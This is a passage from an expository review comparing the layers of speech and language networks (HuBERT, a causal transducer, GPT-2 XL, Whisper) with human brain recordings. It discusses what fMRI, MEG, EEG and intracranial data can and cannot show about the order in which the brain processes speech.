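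The researchers still reasoned that the fifth layer might be dispensable because it appeared to have no counterpart in the brain. They moved the bottleneck there, and the recogniser made fewer errors. Other engineers had arrived at similar designs without looking at brains, so this improvement is weak evidence that the fifth layer lacks a counterpart.

Li and colleagues found a region of the brain that no layer matched especially well. They placed 553 electrodes over the auditory cortex of nine patients and analysed the 197 that responded to speech, of which 53 were on Heschl's gyrus, which contains primary auditory cortex, and 144 were on the STG. They could not record from the auditory nerve or the midbrain, so they simulated 50 nerve fibres and 100 cells of the inferior colliculus, a midbrain relay. They took activations from five networks: HuBERT, the two versions of wav2vec 2.0, a copy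 of HuBERT's architecture trained only to transcribe, and Deep Speech 2, a recurrent speech recogniser.

For each site, the researchers fitted an encoding model and divided the variance it explained by the variance explained by 208 hand-chosen acoustic and phonetic features. A score of 1 means the network did no better than those features. The results for HuBERT were as follows.

| Stage | Type of data | Best layer | Score |
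|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulated | Transformer layer 1 | 1.40 |
| Inferior colliculus | Simulated | Transformer layer 1 | 1.76 |
| Heschl's gyrus | Recorded | Transformer layer 1 | 1.03 |
| STG | Recorded | Transformer layer 10 | 1.23 |

The best layer is early for the first stages and late for the STG, as one would expect. But all twelve transformer layers predicted Heschl's gyrus about equally well, and none did significantly better than the hand-chosen features. The first two rows compare HuBERT with simulations of the ear and midbrain. Its early layers agree with what physiologists built into those simulations, which is weaker evidence than a match with recordings. Without those two rows, only the STG clearly lines up with a particular depth in the network.

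Li and colleagues offer an anatomical reason for the poor result in Heschl's gyrus. The STG also receives input from the thalamus that bypasses primary auditory cortex, so primary auditory cortex may not be the intermediate stage in speech processing that the network's design implies.

Even in the STG, the best layer predicted activity only slightly better than its neighbours did. At 83 electrodes, activity continued throughout the sentence. Layer 10 predicted it best, but not significantly better than the other layers from 6 to 12. At the other 61 electrodes, activity rose briefly when speech began. Layer 5 predicted it best, but was significantly better than only one other transformer layer, the first.

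The study also suggests that deeper layers may predict the STG better because both are sensitive to the sounds that came just before the current one. In a transformer, "attention" weights determine how much each other moment in the sentence contributes to the current one. Li and colleagues checked how closely these weights followed the boundaries of the preceding phonemes and syllables. The agreement increased with depth in the trained network but not in an untrained copy. Layers with closer agreement also predicted the STG better, but they did not predict Heschl's gyrus or the simulated stages better. This correlation covers only twelve layers, and many other properties also change with depth.

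### From Heschl's gyrus to the frontal lobe

All five of those networks were bidirectional, and the recordings did not include the frontal lobe. Keshishian and colleagues addressed both points with their causal transducer. The figures below come from their February 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, as Fadelli reported in March 2026.

The fifteen patients listened to about 30 minutes of stories read by four speakers. The researchers paused the stories at random and asked the patients to repeat the last sentence, which all of them could do. They measured the strength of each electrode's signal between 70 and 150 cycles per second, which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. Of the 291 sites that responded to speech, 249 were in auditory cortex and 42 in the inferior frontal gyrus, so the frontal results come from far fewer sites.

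The transducer had learned to turn speech into letters from about 2,000 hours of English telephone conversations. It received the same stories as the patients, and the researchers saved the activations of its six encoder layers and its one prediction layer. For each layer and electrode, they fitted an encoding model that predicts the response y from the activations X after a delay δ:

y(t) = X(t − δ)β + c + ε

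β stands for the weights, c for a constant and ε for the error. The delay lets the brain lag behind the network. Each layer and electrode had its own delay and ridge penalty, which the researchers chose by cross-validation.

The prediction layer required an extra step because it advances one letter at a time, without timing information. The researchers calculated which moment of the audio most probably corresponded to each letter, then stretched the layer's activations to match that timing so they could treat it like any other layer.

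Assigning each electrode to the layer that predicts it best ignores how much better that layer does than the others. If the fourth encoder layer predicts an electrode with a correlation of 0.31 and the third with 0.30, the electrode counts as a fourth-layer site, just as it would if the third layer's correlation were 0.10. The ties in HuBERT suggest that such small differences are common, so the assignment of any one electrode means little, and the pattern across many electrodes is more informative.

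The clearest pattern was that sites further from the centre of primary auditory cortex tended to have deeper best-matching layers (Spearman correlation 0.61). The matching layers became deeper from the inner part of Heschl's gyrus to the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, and deeper again towards that gyrus's back and front ends and the inferior frontal gyrus. The network's advantage over a plain spectrogram was also larger at sites matched by deeper layers (correlation 0.58).

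The correlation between layer depth and the delay of the brain's response was weaker, at 0.37. Depth shares about 38 per cent of its variance in rank with distance, but only 14 per cent with delay. If the brain processed information in a strict chain, depth should correlate closely with both, whereas regions that work partly in parallel could produce a clear order in space but a less clear one in time.

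Two problems limit what the 0.61 correlation shows. First, the significance tests treat the 291 sites as independent, although neighbouring electrodes in one patient's brain pick up related activity. This doesn't change the correlation itself but makes it look more certain than it should. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own study. Second, a correlation of this size does not require seven distinct stages. Layer depth and distance from primary auditory cortex would still correlate strongly if nearby sites all matched early layers best and the rest all matched late ones, which is the two-step arrangement Tuckute and colleagues found with fMRI.

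The researchers' chart of layers by region scales each layer separately to show where that layer is relatively most common. A layer can therefore peak in the back of the superior temporal gyrus (STG) even if other layers outnumber it there, so the chart does not settle whether network layers line up with stages of the brain.

The inferior frontal gyrus matched the later layers, especially the prediction layer, which receives the letters the network already produced. Keshishian and colleagues take this as a sign that the region combines information about words from earlier stages. Hullett and colleagues, however, found that some frontal sites respond very early and follow the frequency content of the sound. Both could be right if neighbouring frontal sites do different jobs, but then it would be misleading to label the whole region "late".

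### What the matched layers encode

To find out what the matched layers and regions have in common, Keshishian and colleagues ran a second set of regressions, which predicted the activity of each electrode and each network unit from a list of speech features:

- the spectrogram, sudden changes in loudness, and pitch;
- the identity of each phoneme, and how probable it is after the one before;
- how common each word is;
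- lexical surprisal and entropy, which describe how the sounds so far narrow down the possible words;
- semantic neighbourhood density, a measure of how close a word is to others that occur in similar contexts.

Surprisal shows how such a feature works. For the i-th phoneme of a word it is

S(i) = −log₂(Fᵢ / Fᵢ₋₁)

where Fᵢ is the total frequency of all words that begin with the same i phonemes. Suppose words that share the first two sounds of "bark" occur 800 times in a sample, and words that share the first three occur 200 times. The third sound then has a surprisal of −log₂(200/800), or 2 bits. Entropy is highest when many words are still possible and none of them is much more common than the others.

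To test whether a site encoded a feature, the researchers replaced that feature with a scrambled version and measured how much prediction accuracy fell. They repeated this 100 times for each feature. The scrambling preserved simpler properties. For phonemes, they swapped pronunciations only between words with the same number of phonemes, so "bark" might get the sounds of "milk" every time it occurred. A drop in accuracy then reflects which phonemes occurred rather than their number or timing.

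Features of words and word meanings were more widespread outside primary auditory cortex than within it, and more so in the network's deep layers than in its early ones. The features also appeared in a similar order over time in the brain and the network. According to Mesgarani, quoted by Fadelli, both go through a "nearly identical sequence" from acoustic to phonetic, lexical and semantic information.

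The evidence for the last of these stages is thin. In the comparison with the brain, "semantic" refers to neighbourhood density, a single number per word that can be the same for two words with unrelated meanings. The researchers also had a much richer description of meaning in context, taken from GPT-2, but it contained too many numbers for this kind of regression, so they used it only to examine the transducer.

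The sequence is also less clear in other networks. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis on HuBERT and calculated how much variance each group of features explained that no other group could. At the end of the convolutional layers, acoustic features uniquely explained 20 per cent and phonetic features less than 2 per cent. From the fourth transformer layer, phonetic features explained more than acoustic ones, but never as much as 4 per cent. Pitch remained present at all depths in HuBERT, whereas in the transducer it was strong only in the early layers. The transducer is trained to produce the same letters whoever is speaking, which favours discarding information about the speaker's voice. A listener needs both the words and the voice, and Keshishian and colleagues list this as a difference between their model and the brain.

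### French and untrained networks

Keshishian and colleagues examined three more transducers to find out where the order of features comes from. One was trained on English, one was trained on French, and one was untrained, with random weights. The researchers ran the English stories through all three and tried to recover the speech features from each layer.

The untrained network encoded hardly any linguistic feature better than the plain spectrogram did. Like the English network, the French network encoded pitch. It also represented phonemes, phoneme sequences and word frequency better than the untrained network did, but not the other features of English words. CKA showed the same pattern, with the English and French networks similar in their first three layers and increasingly different after that, while the untrained network differed from the English one from the start. Depth alone therefore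 does not produce the progression from sounds to words. The early part transfers between languages, but the later part has to be learned for each language.

The researchers did not compare any of these three networks with the brain, and none of the networks was causal, because no causal French version was available. The controls show that training on English creates English word features inside a network, but not that a French or untrained transducer would predict the patients' brain activity worse. Fadelli writes that the brain-like strategy emerged only with training on a specific language, which is more than the experiment showed.

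Li and colleagues trained one HuBERT on English and another on Mandarin, and recorded brain activity from native speakers of each language as they listened to both. The English network predicted English speakers' responses to English better than their responses to Mandarin, and the advantage roughly doubled between the end of the convolutional layers and the tenth transformer layer. The Mandarin network predicted Mandarin speakers' responses to Mandarin better than their responses to English. A plain spectrogram predicted the responses to both languages about equally well.

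This is better evidence that deep layers and the STG share something specific to a language, but only three Mandarin speakers took part. In each comparison, the network had also been trained on the listeners' native language, and only the speech changed. The lower score for foreign speech could therefore arise because the network wasn't trained on it, because the listeners were unfamiliar with it, or both.

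### The left hemisphere

Keshishian and colleagues found that the brain sites matching the transducer's deeper layers were mostly in the left hemisphere. The transducer has no counterpart to this uneven division of work between hemispheres, because it turns sound into letters along a single path.

Part of this overall difference could reflect where surgeons placed the electrodes. On the left, 51 of the 177 responsive sites were in the front of the STG or the inferior frontal gyrus, where deep layers are common, compared with only 10 of 114 on the right. Comparisons within a region avoid most of this problem. They showed no difference between the hemispheres in either part of Heschl's gyrus, but deeper layers on the left in the middle and back of the STG, in the inferior frontal gyrus, and in the planum temporale, an area just behind Heschl's gyrus. No comparison was possible in the front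 of the STG, because none of the 13 sites there on the right responded to speech.

The transducer has nothing that corresponds to this split, and it also lacks the connections through which later regions of the brain influence earlier ones. In Fadelli's article, Mesgarani wonders whether networks with two pathways would help explain why the brain favours one side for language. For now, a layer can match the left STG better than the right, but the model does not explain why.

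### The pull of the middle layers

Other work on speech suggests a simpler pattern, in which a network's middle layers predict brain activity best. *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* cites a systematic benchmark in which the middle layers of self-supervised speech models predicted best. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* reports a similar result for Whisper, using recordings from nine patients who had listened to a half-hour podcast, with 1,330 electrodes in auditory, premotor and language regions. The study fitted an encoding model to the four seconds around the start of each word. Intermediate layers had the highest scores when averaged over electrodes and patients. Early layers did best shortly before and around the start of a word, and middle layers did best afterwards.

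When scores are averaged over electrodes, the middle layer can score highest even if it isn't the best match for any region. Suppose a network has three layers and the recordings come from two regions. The early, middle and late layers score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10 in one region, and 0.10, 0.28 and 0.30 in the other. The middle layer then has the highest average, at 0.28, compared with 0.20 for each of the others. A higher average for middle layers is therefore compatible with the layers lining up in order with brain regions, and only separate results for each region can show whether they do.

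Studies that separate the regions still find that the last layers of many networks fit auditory cortex poorly. In Tuckute and colleagues' fMRI data, the deepest layers were almost never the best predictors of any voxel's response. The output layer of Wingfield and colleagues' speech recogniser did not match any of the brain activity they analysed. Li and colleagues found that wav2vec 2.0's deep layers became worse at predicting the STG after further training on transcripts. The last layers have to produce a particular output, such as a letter or a category label, and auditory cortex may not use that format.

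The transducer appears to be an exception, since its last layers did match brain activity. But they matched best in the inferior frontal gyrus, which those three studies left out. Whisper is harder to fit into this account, because its middle layers matched best on average even though the recordings extended well beyond auditory cortex. But the study used only Whisper's audio encoder, not the decoder that writes the text, so the deepest layer it tested is not the last layer of the full model.

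The Whisper study's method may also have narrowed the differences between layers. The second network that made its predictions did better than a linear model, but it could also have computed, from an early layer, some of what Whisper computes only in later layers. In that case, an early layer would score almost as well as a deeper one. Extra flexibility does not always hide the order of the layers, though. In the vision study by Storrs and colleagues, the expected order appeared only after the researchers reweighted the networks' features to fit the brain.

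## Why does the timing of the brain recording matter?

Researchers can match network layers to brain regions using any recording that can tell the regions apart. To show that the brain forms its representations in the same order as the network, they also need a recording fast enough to separate successive processing steps, which in speech are fractions of a second apart. fMRI is too slow for this. EEG, MEG and intracranial EEG are fast enough, but each either locates activity imprecisely or covers only part of the brain.

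### Six words in one fMRI volume

fMRI measures neural activity indirectly. Active neurons need more oxygen, so more blood flows to them. *Automatic Speech Recognition from Neural Signals* explains that haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and that the scanner detects the difference. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. In studies of speech, the scanner often takes about two seconds to produce one image of the whole brain, known as a volume.

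A two-second volume covers several words of speech. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, played patients a 30-minute podcast of 5,000 words, which is about 2.8 words per second, or five to six per volume. In the story used for *The Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Phoneme Encoding in Aging and Aphasia*, the median phoneme lasted 70 milliseconds. A volume could therefore hold about 28 phonemes, although pauses and long vowels reduce the number. "The bark echoed across the yard" has six words and about 20 phonemes, so it would fill roughly one volume.

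The blood response is also late and drawn out. According to Guest and Love, in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, it trails neural activity by two seconds, peaks at five to six seconds and returns to baseline at around ten. Responses to successive words therefore overlap, and to a rough approximation they add up:

B(t) = Σₖ h(k) n(t − k)

Here B(t) is the BOLD signal at time t, n(t − k) is the neural activity k seconds earlier, and h(k) is the strength of the blood response after k seconds. Since h(k) is well above zero only when k is between about two and ten seconds, each volume mixes the responses to eight seconds of speech, or about 22 words at the podcast's pace.

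Encoding models can allow for the delay. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) predicts each fMRI volume from a network's activations two, four, six and eight seconds earlier, using a regression to weight the four delays. This lines up the network with the recording, but only in steps of two seconds.

Suppose the superior temporal gyrus responds to a word after 100 milliseconds and the inferior frontal gyrus after 400. That 300-millisecond difference is less than a sixth of the time between fMRI volumes. Even if researchers averaged enough data to detect it, they could not be sure of its cause. Guest and Love note that blood vessels differ between brain regions, so one region's signal could rise later than another's even if their neurons fired at the same time. Longer delays may be easier to detect. *Temporal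 propagation of neural state boundaries in naturalistic context* cites an earlier report that higher-level brain networks lagged behind lower-level ones during stories but not at rest.

### Why slow scans still match networks

A voxel contains about a million neurons, and fMRI adds up their activity over both space and time. Guest and Love compare this to adding 3 + 5 or 6 + 2, where you can't tell from the total of 8 which numbers were added. This loss of detail makes it surprising that RSA works on fMRI data at all.

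Guest and Love's explanation is that the brain's code must be smooth in two ways. First, neurons with similar preferences must lie close enough together for some voxels to respond differently from others. If every voxel held the same mixture of neurons, they would all respond alike. Second, similar stimuli must evoke similar patterns, a property they call functional smoothness. A hash function, which computers use to give each piece of data an arbitrary code, lacks this property. A brain region that worked like one could store "bark" and "park", but their patterns would be no more alike than those for "bark" and "piano", so RSA would find no structure to compare.

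fMRI would also miss any information that depends on precise timing. If a neuron fires ten times in a burst for one sound and ten times at even intervals for another, the BOLD signal is roughly the same. The success of fMRI does not show that the brain makes no use of such codes, only that it cannot rely on them alone.

Guest and Love also found that functional smoothness declines with depth in artificial networks. In untrained networks, the correlation between the similarities of inputs and the similarities of the resulting activations fell from 0.86 after one layer to 0.22 after eight. They saw a related change in Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. In a middle layer, its activations for lions were more similar to those for robins than to those for guitars, but in a late layer, its activations for mopeds were no more similar to those for sports cars than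 to those for robins. If late brain regions resemble late layers, RSA on fMRI data should find less structure in those regions. A weak match between a deep layer and a late brain region could then reflect the limits of fMRI, even if the two were alike.

Speech poses a harder test because its units are so short. In *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex*, Gong, Huth and colleagues (2023) detected responses to particular phonemes in 11 people who listened to more than two hours of stories, though they acknowledge that looking for such fast events in the slow BOLD signal seems counter-intuitive. The number of times each phoneme occurs varies from one fMRI volume to the next. If a voxel responds more strongly to /s/ than to other sounds, its signal rises after a stretch of speech with many /s/ sounds, and an encoding model can detect this.

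Such counts contain little information about order. "Park" and "carp" contain the same phonemes, so a count of single phonemes cannot distinguish them. Gong and colleagues also counted pairs of neighbouring phonemes, which differ between the two words, and these pairs explained more of the brain's response than single phonemes or groups of three did. Counting pairs recovers some of the order of the sounds, but not the order in which the brain processed them, because every stage of processing for both words falls within the same few volumes.

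Training a network on slow brain recordings can even improve its predictions of fast ones. Vaidya and colleagues further trained WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, to predict fMRI recordings of three people, who had each heard almost 18 hours of stories or more. They then froze the network and used it in encoding models of intracranial recordings from nine other people. The extra training reduced the power of the prediction error by 1.16 per cent for fluctuations slower than 0.25 cycles per second, the fastest the fMRI data could capture, and by 0.6 per cent for faster ones.

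The gains are small but consistent, and they remained when the researchers kept only one fMRI measurement every four seconds. The missing timing came from the sound itself, which WavLM received, and from the intracranial data, which the researchers used to fit the delay between sound and response. The network appears to have learned from the fMRI data which features of speech matter to the brain, but not when the brain responds to them.

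### Recordings that keep up with speech

EEG and MEG record the fields that neural activity produces, so they avoid the delay of the blood response. They commonly take 500 to 1,000 measurements per second. Intracranial EEG is as fast and records from much closer to the neurons. Studies of speech usually use its high-gamma signal, which is the strength of activity between about 70 and 200 cycles per second. Vaidya and colleagues describe this signal as probably the closest electrical counterpart to the BOLD signal.

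EEG recordings are blurred, and they may also capture different aspects of brain activity than studies that use high gamma. The tissue between the brain and the sensor weakens high frequencies most, and muscle activity overlaps with what is left, so EEG studies rely on slower fluctuations.

Researchers also give up some of this temporal resolution in their analyses. Goldstein and colleagues averaged the high-gamma signal over 200-millisecond windows, each long enough for almost three phonemes. That is still a tenth of the time it typically takes to acquire an fMRI volume.

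Even in a fast recording, the brain's responses to successive speech sounds overlap. Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, recorded MEG from 21 people listening to stories and found that the brain holds the three most recent speech sounds at once. In the study of ageing and aphasia, researchers could recover phonetic features from the EEG of older adults for about 0.53 seconds, more than seven times the median phoneme length. Part of this overlap is in the brain itself, but a fast recording lets researchers see when each response begins and ends.

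An early response can also be a high-level one. *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 54 linguistic features, from phonetic features up to syntax and meaning, could be recovered from MEG. Syntactic operations became detectable 190 milliseconds before the end of a word, features of the word's form 130 milliseconds before, and phonetic features 40 milliseconds before. Context may allow a listener to work out a word's role in the sentence before hearing its last sound. A study that assumes deeper layers must match later responses therefore needs to test that assumption about the brain.

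RSA can also use this temporal detail. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared EEG with 12 language models that accept audio. Each RDM compared different moments within one sentence rather than different stimuli. The match was strongest between 250 and 500 milliseconds, when EEG responses are known to reflect how well a word fits its context. The ranking of the models was much less stable. On one of the two datasets, the model with the lowest Spearman RSA score had the highest linear CKA score.

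### The same pictures in MEG and fMRI

Researchers can work around the limits of each instrument by using two with the same stimuli. In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) showed 118 photographs of objects to 15 people, once during MEG and once during fMRI. They compared both recordings with an eight-layer network they had trained to recognise objects.

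The study used RSA throughout. For fMRI and the network, the distance between two photographs was one minus the Spearman correlation of their patterns. For MEG, it was how accurately a classifier could use the sensor readings to tell the two photographs apart. The MEG data produced one RDM per millisecond, from 100 milliseconds before a photograph appeared to a second afterwards. The fMRI data produced one RDM for each small patch of cortex, with no time dimension. All the RDMs covered the same 6,903 pairs of photographs, so the researchers could correlate each layer's RDM with any MEG or fMRI RDM.

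In the fMRI data, the early layers matched regions at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins, and the later layers matched regions further forward. In the MEG data, the layers' best matches came roughly 100 to 160 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. The fMRI scanner took a 3D image every 750 milliseconds, which is fast for fMRI, but that interval is still more than ten times as long as the range of MEG times.

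The layers followed the brain's order less consistently in time than in space. Across all eight layers, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time at which it best matched brain activity was 0.35. The correlation was weakly negative for the first four layers and strongly positive for the last four. A network trained to recognise scenes gave a similar correlation of 0.44, but networks trained on randomly labelled photographs or on noise showed no order in time.

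An untrained network still matched the MEG data to some extent, but in reverse order (a correlation of −0.6). A network can therefore resemble brain activity without its representations following the same order as the brain's, and only a recording with precise timing could have shown this.

Photographs are also easier to study than speech. Each one appeared for half a second, followed by a pause of about a second, so the brain's response had time to fade. Words in a story come without such gaps, so studies of natural speech usually align the recording to the onsets of thousands of words and analyse the brain activity around each one.

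### Layers in order within one region

Goldstein and colleagues did this with nine epilepsy patients, who listened to the podcast while electrodes recorded activity from the surface of their brains. The researchers ran a transcript through GPT-2 XL, a text-based language model with 48 layers, and reduced each layer's activations for each word to 50 numbers. They then fitted an encoding model for every combination of layer, electrode and time lag. The lags ranged from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds.

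For each layer, the researchers averaged the scores over the electrodes in a region and found the lag with the highest average. They then correlated these lags with the layers' positions in the network. The main analysis covered the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, but the pattern also appeared for words it had failed to predict and with a second model, Llama 2.

| Region | Electrodes | Correlation of depth and best lag (Spearman) |
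|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Front of superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

In the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe, the first layer matched best about 100 milliseconds before a word began, and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. The middle of the superior temporal gyrus, which is close to primary auditory cortex, showed no clear order across layers. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that models with acoustic features might describe this area better, since GPT-2 XL receives only text.

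In three of the four regions, the same patch of cortex matched early layers first and deep layers later. This differs from the textbook view that each region corresponds to one stage of the network. Goldstein and colleagues propose that a single region may perform over time the steps that the network performs across its layers, which would make the brain more like a recurrent network.

The result may also help explain why a network's middle layers so often score highest. In the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22 of 48 had the highest score when the researchers averaged over all lags. fMRI similarly adds up the early and late responses, so a study that used only fMRI could find that middle layers fit this region best and miss the sequence.

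The sequence might have a simpler cause. In the podcast, a new word begins every 360 milliseconds, so a window around one word also contains activity related to its neighbours. The first layers might mostly represent the previous word and the last layers the current one, with a gradual blend in between. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger sequence than the artificial ones, so blending does not fully explain it.

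### How the temporal score works

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) asked whether this order holds for language models in general. They compared 22 models, nearly all text-based, with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks.

Their regression predicts a layer's activations from the MEG sensor readings, the reverse of an encoding model. They took nine layers from each model, evenly spaced between 10 and 90 per cent of its depth. They sampled the brain signal 30 times per second, from 2.5 seconds before each word to 3 seconds after, and fitted a separate ridge regression for each layer at each time point. The alignment score R is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on words that were not used to fit the regression.

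The next step is to find when each layer matches the brain best. The single highest point can be misleading if the curve is flat at the top, so Raugel and colleagues take the middle of the peak:

Tₗ = the mean of all times t at which Rₗ(t) ≥ 0.95 × max Rₗ

For example, if a layer's score peaks at 0.20 and stays at 0.19 or above from 300 to 420 milliseconds, its T is 360 milliseconds. The temporal score is the Pearson correlation between T and depth across the nine layers. A score of 1 means T increases with depth along a straight line, and a score near 0 means T and depth have no linear relationship.

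The temporal score for the nine main models together was 0.99. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, had the lowest individual score, at 0.85. Two of the others, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are not standard transformers, so the order does not depend on that design. Untrained versions of the models did not show this order.

### Larger models and longer contexts

To isolate the effect of size, Raugel and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the same data in the same way. The temporal score rose from 0.44 for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), to 0.96 for the largest, which has 12 billion. The gains levelled off among the larger models, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better than one with 3 billion.

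Context had a similar effect. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a temporal score of 0.19 when it received each word on its own and 0.93 when it had 1,000 words of context. Most of the increase came within the first 50 words. This may be because deeper layers mainly combine a word with what came before it, which they cannot do with a single word.

Size and context may not be the direct causes. Larger models and models given longer contexts also tend to predict the next word better, and Raugel and colleagues could not fully separate these factors. Layers are also difficult to compare across model sizes. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, an intracranial study, found that the layer that best predicts brain activity comes relatively earlier in larger models. The middle layers of a small model and a large one may therefore not do the same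 job.

### What a score of 0.99 leaves open

The 0.99 comes from averaging the nine models' times before calculating the correlation, and averaging reduces noise. Suppose each model had a temporal score of 0.90, with the same underlying trend and independent errors. Noise would then make up 19 per cent of the variance in each model's T. Averaging nine models would divide the noise variance by nine and raise the correlation to 0.99. The actual errors are not fully independent, because all the models are compared with the same brain recordings, but the individual scores are a better guide to how any one model behaves.

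Each score is calculated from only nine points. If the layers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.43 to 0.97 for a score of 0.85, −0.32 to 0.85 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.82 to 0.99 for the largest. The difference between the smallest and largest models is fairly convincing, but small differences between models are not. Neighbouring layers are in fact far from independent, because each builds on the output of the one before.

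The temporal score also doesn't measure how far apart the layers' best times are, so it can't show whether the brain runs through the sequence faster in one region than in another. Nine layers would score 1 whether they peaked exactly 10 milliseconds apart or exactly 100. In Goldstein and colleagues' data, the front of the superior temporal gyrus and the temporal pole had almost the same correlation, although the layers' peaks were significantly more spread out in the temporal pole.

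Three listeners are too few to show much about how people differ. Raugel and colleagues averaged over the three to reduce noise, and could not calculate meaningful error bars across people. They found a similar order in each person separately, which makes it unlikely that one unusual listener produced the result. They chose the dataset despite its small number of listeners because ten hours per person allows a much more precise regression than the usual hour or two.

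A model's temporal score is also different from its alignment score. Across the models and context lengths in the study, the two had a correlation of 0.54, so they shared about 29 per cent of their variance. The bidirectional models, for example, had alignment scores similar to those of the other models but much lower temporal scores.

### What the fast recordings miss

Activity is hard to locate with MEG, especially when it comes from deep in the brain. Raugel and colleagues used all the sensors together, so their temporal score could be the same whether the sequence unfolds within single regions, as in Goldstein and colleagues' study, or as activity passes from one region to the next.

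Intracranial electrodes locate activity well, but only where doctors have placed them. Goldstein and colleagues had 1,339 electrodes but used only 93 to analyze the four regions, and their result for the temporal pole comes from six. fMRI covers the whole brain in healthy volunteers. Using it, Gong and colleagues found responses to phonemes across large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes in both hemispheres, well beyond the areas previously linked to phonemes. Few patients have electrodes in more than a small part of the cortex that responded.

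Different instruments can also give different results for the same stimuli. For *A multivariate comparison of electroencephalogram and functional magnetic resonance imaging to electrocorticogram*, Ebrahiminia, Cichy and Khaligh-Razavi (2022) recorded EEG and fMRI from 21 volunteers who viewed 125 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. They compared the results with existing electrocorticogram recordings from 11 patients who had seen the same pictures. Of the patients' 912 electrodes, only 111 responded selectively to what was in the pictures.

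When the researchers pooled all the intracranial electrodes, RSA showed that EEG and the intracranial recordings had similar representations during two periods, 154 to 222 and 274 to 376 milliseconds after a picture appeared. When they analysed six visual regions separately, five matched EEG at some point, and three of these first did so between 100 and 119 milliseconds. fMRI matched the intracranial recordings in only two of the six, the inferior occipital and fusiform regions. On a separate measure, based on how well a classifier could identify each category, agreement was weaker where the fMRI signal was noisier. The ear canals are known to distort the signal in nearby parts of the temporal lobe, which is a problem for research on speech because much of the auditory stream runs through that lobe.

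A network layer that matches intracranial recordings but not fMRI, or the reverse, may still resemble the brain, because the two kinds of recording do not fully match each other. Part of that mismatch may come from comparing different people, and results for pictures may not carry over to speech.

Even where fMRI and the intracranial recordings agreed, they matched at two separate times. The single fMRI pattern resembled the electrical activity at around 100 and 250 milliseconds in the inferior occipital region, and at about 100 and 300 milliseconds in the fusiform region. Ebrahiminia and colleagues suggest that the first peak may reflect signals travelling up from the eyes and the second may reflect feedback from later regions. A network layer that matches the fMRI pattern in one of these regions could correspond to either response, and fMRI alone cannot show which.

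## What is lost when a text model stands in for a listener?

In many comparisons of language models with the brain, the volunteer hears a story while the model receives a transcript of it. Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with brain recordings from podcast listeners in this way, and nearly all of the 22 models Raugel and colleagues tested were text-based. Both studies found a clear order across layers, so a network that never receives sound evidently has something in common with a listening brain. What they share depends on how the sound and the transcript differ.

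### What a transcript leaves out and what it adds

A transcript of "The bark echoed across the yard" leaves out the speaker's voice, including its loudness, pitch and accent, and the duration of each word. In everyday conversations of hospital patients recorded for *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025), the median word lasted 189 milliseconds, and durations ranged from 12 milliseconds for an "I" to two seconds for "hysterical".

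Text also omits prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, which can turn the same words into a question or a complaint. Prosody may affect alignment scores. When Yang and colleagues compared audio language models with EEG, they sorted the sentences by acoustic signs of emotion. Sentences with a negative tone had lower rank-based RSA scores but higher covariance-based scores. The sentences also differed in wording, so tone may not be the only cause.

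A transcript also marks word boundaries with spaces. Speakers rarely pause between words, so a listener has to work out where each one ends. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* reports cortical recordings in which the superior temporal gyrus (STG) responded similarly to the vowels and consonants of familiar and foreign languages. The STG showed enhanced encoding of word boundaries, word frequency and typical sound sequences only when the listener knew the language. The transcriber has therefore already done part of the STG's work by separating the words.

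A transcript removes uncertainty that a listener faces. Spelling separates "flour" from "flower", and a transcriber can replay a mumbled word until it makes sense. The model also receives each word whole, whereas a listener who has heard only the first three sounds of "bark" cannot yet rule out "barn". If the transcript has punctuation, it restores a little of the prosody, as interpreted by the transcriber.

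### Tying words to moments in a recording

Text doesn't record when each word was spoken, so researchers have to add the timing. They run the audio and the transcript through a program called a forced aligner, which finds when the speaker said each word. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes the result as a list of pairs (W, t), where W is a word and t is its onset time. Researchers then assign the model's activation vector for each word to that word's onset time.

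An fMRI volume covers several words, so researchers have to merge several vectors into one. A common tool is the Lanczos filter, which computes

z(T) = Σⱼ L(T − tⱼ) xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector for word j, tⱼ is its onset and T is the time of the volume. The weight L is largest for words close to T and fades over the neighbouring volumes. Summing the vectors this way erases most of the word order within a volume. It can also reintroduce the pace of speech, which the transcript doesn't record. Unless researchers rescale the weights to add up to one, a volume with seven words will tend to have a larger z than one with three.

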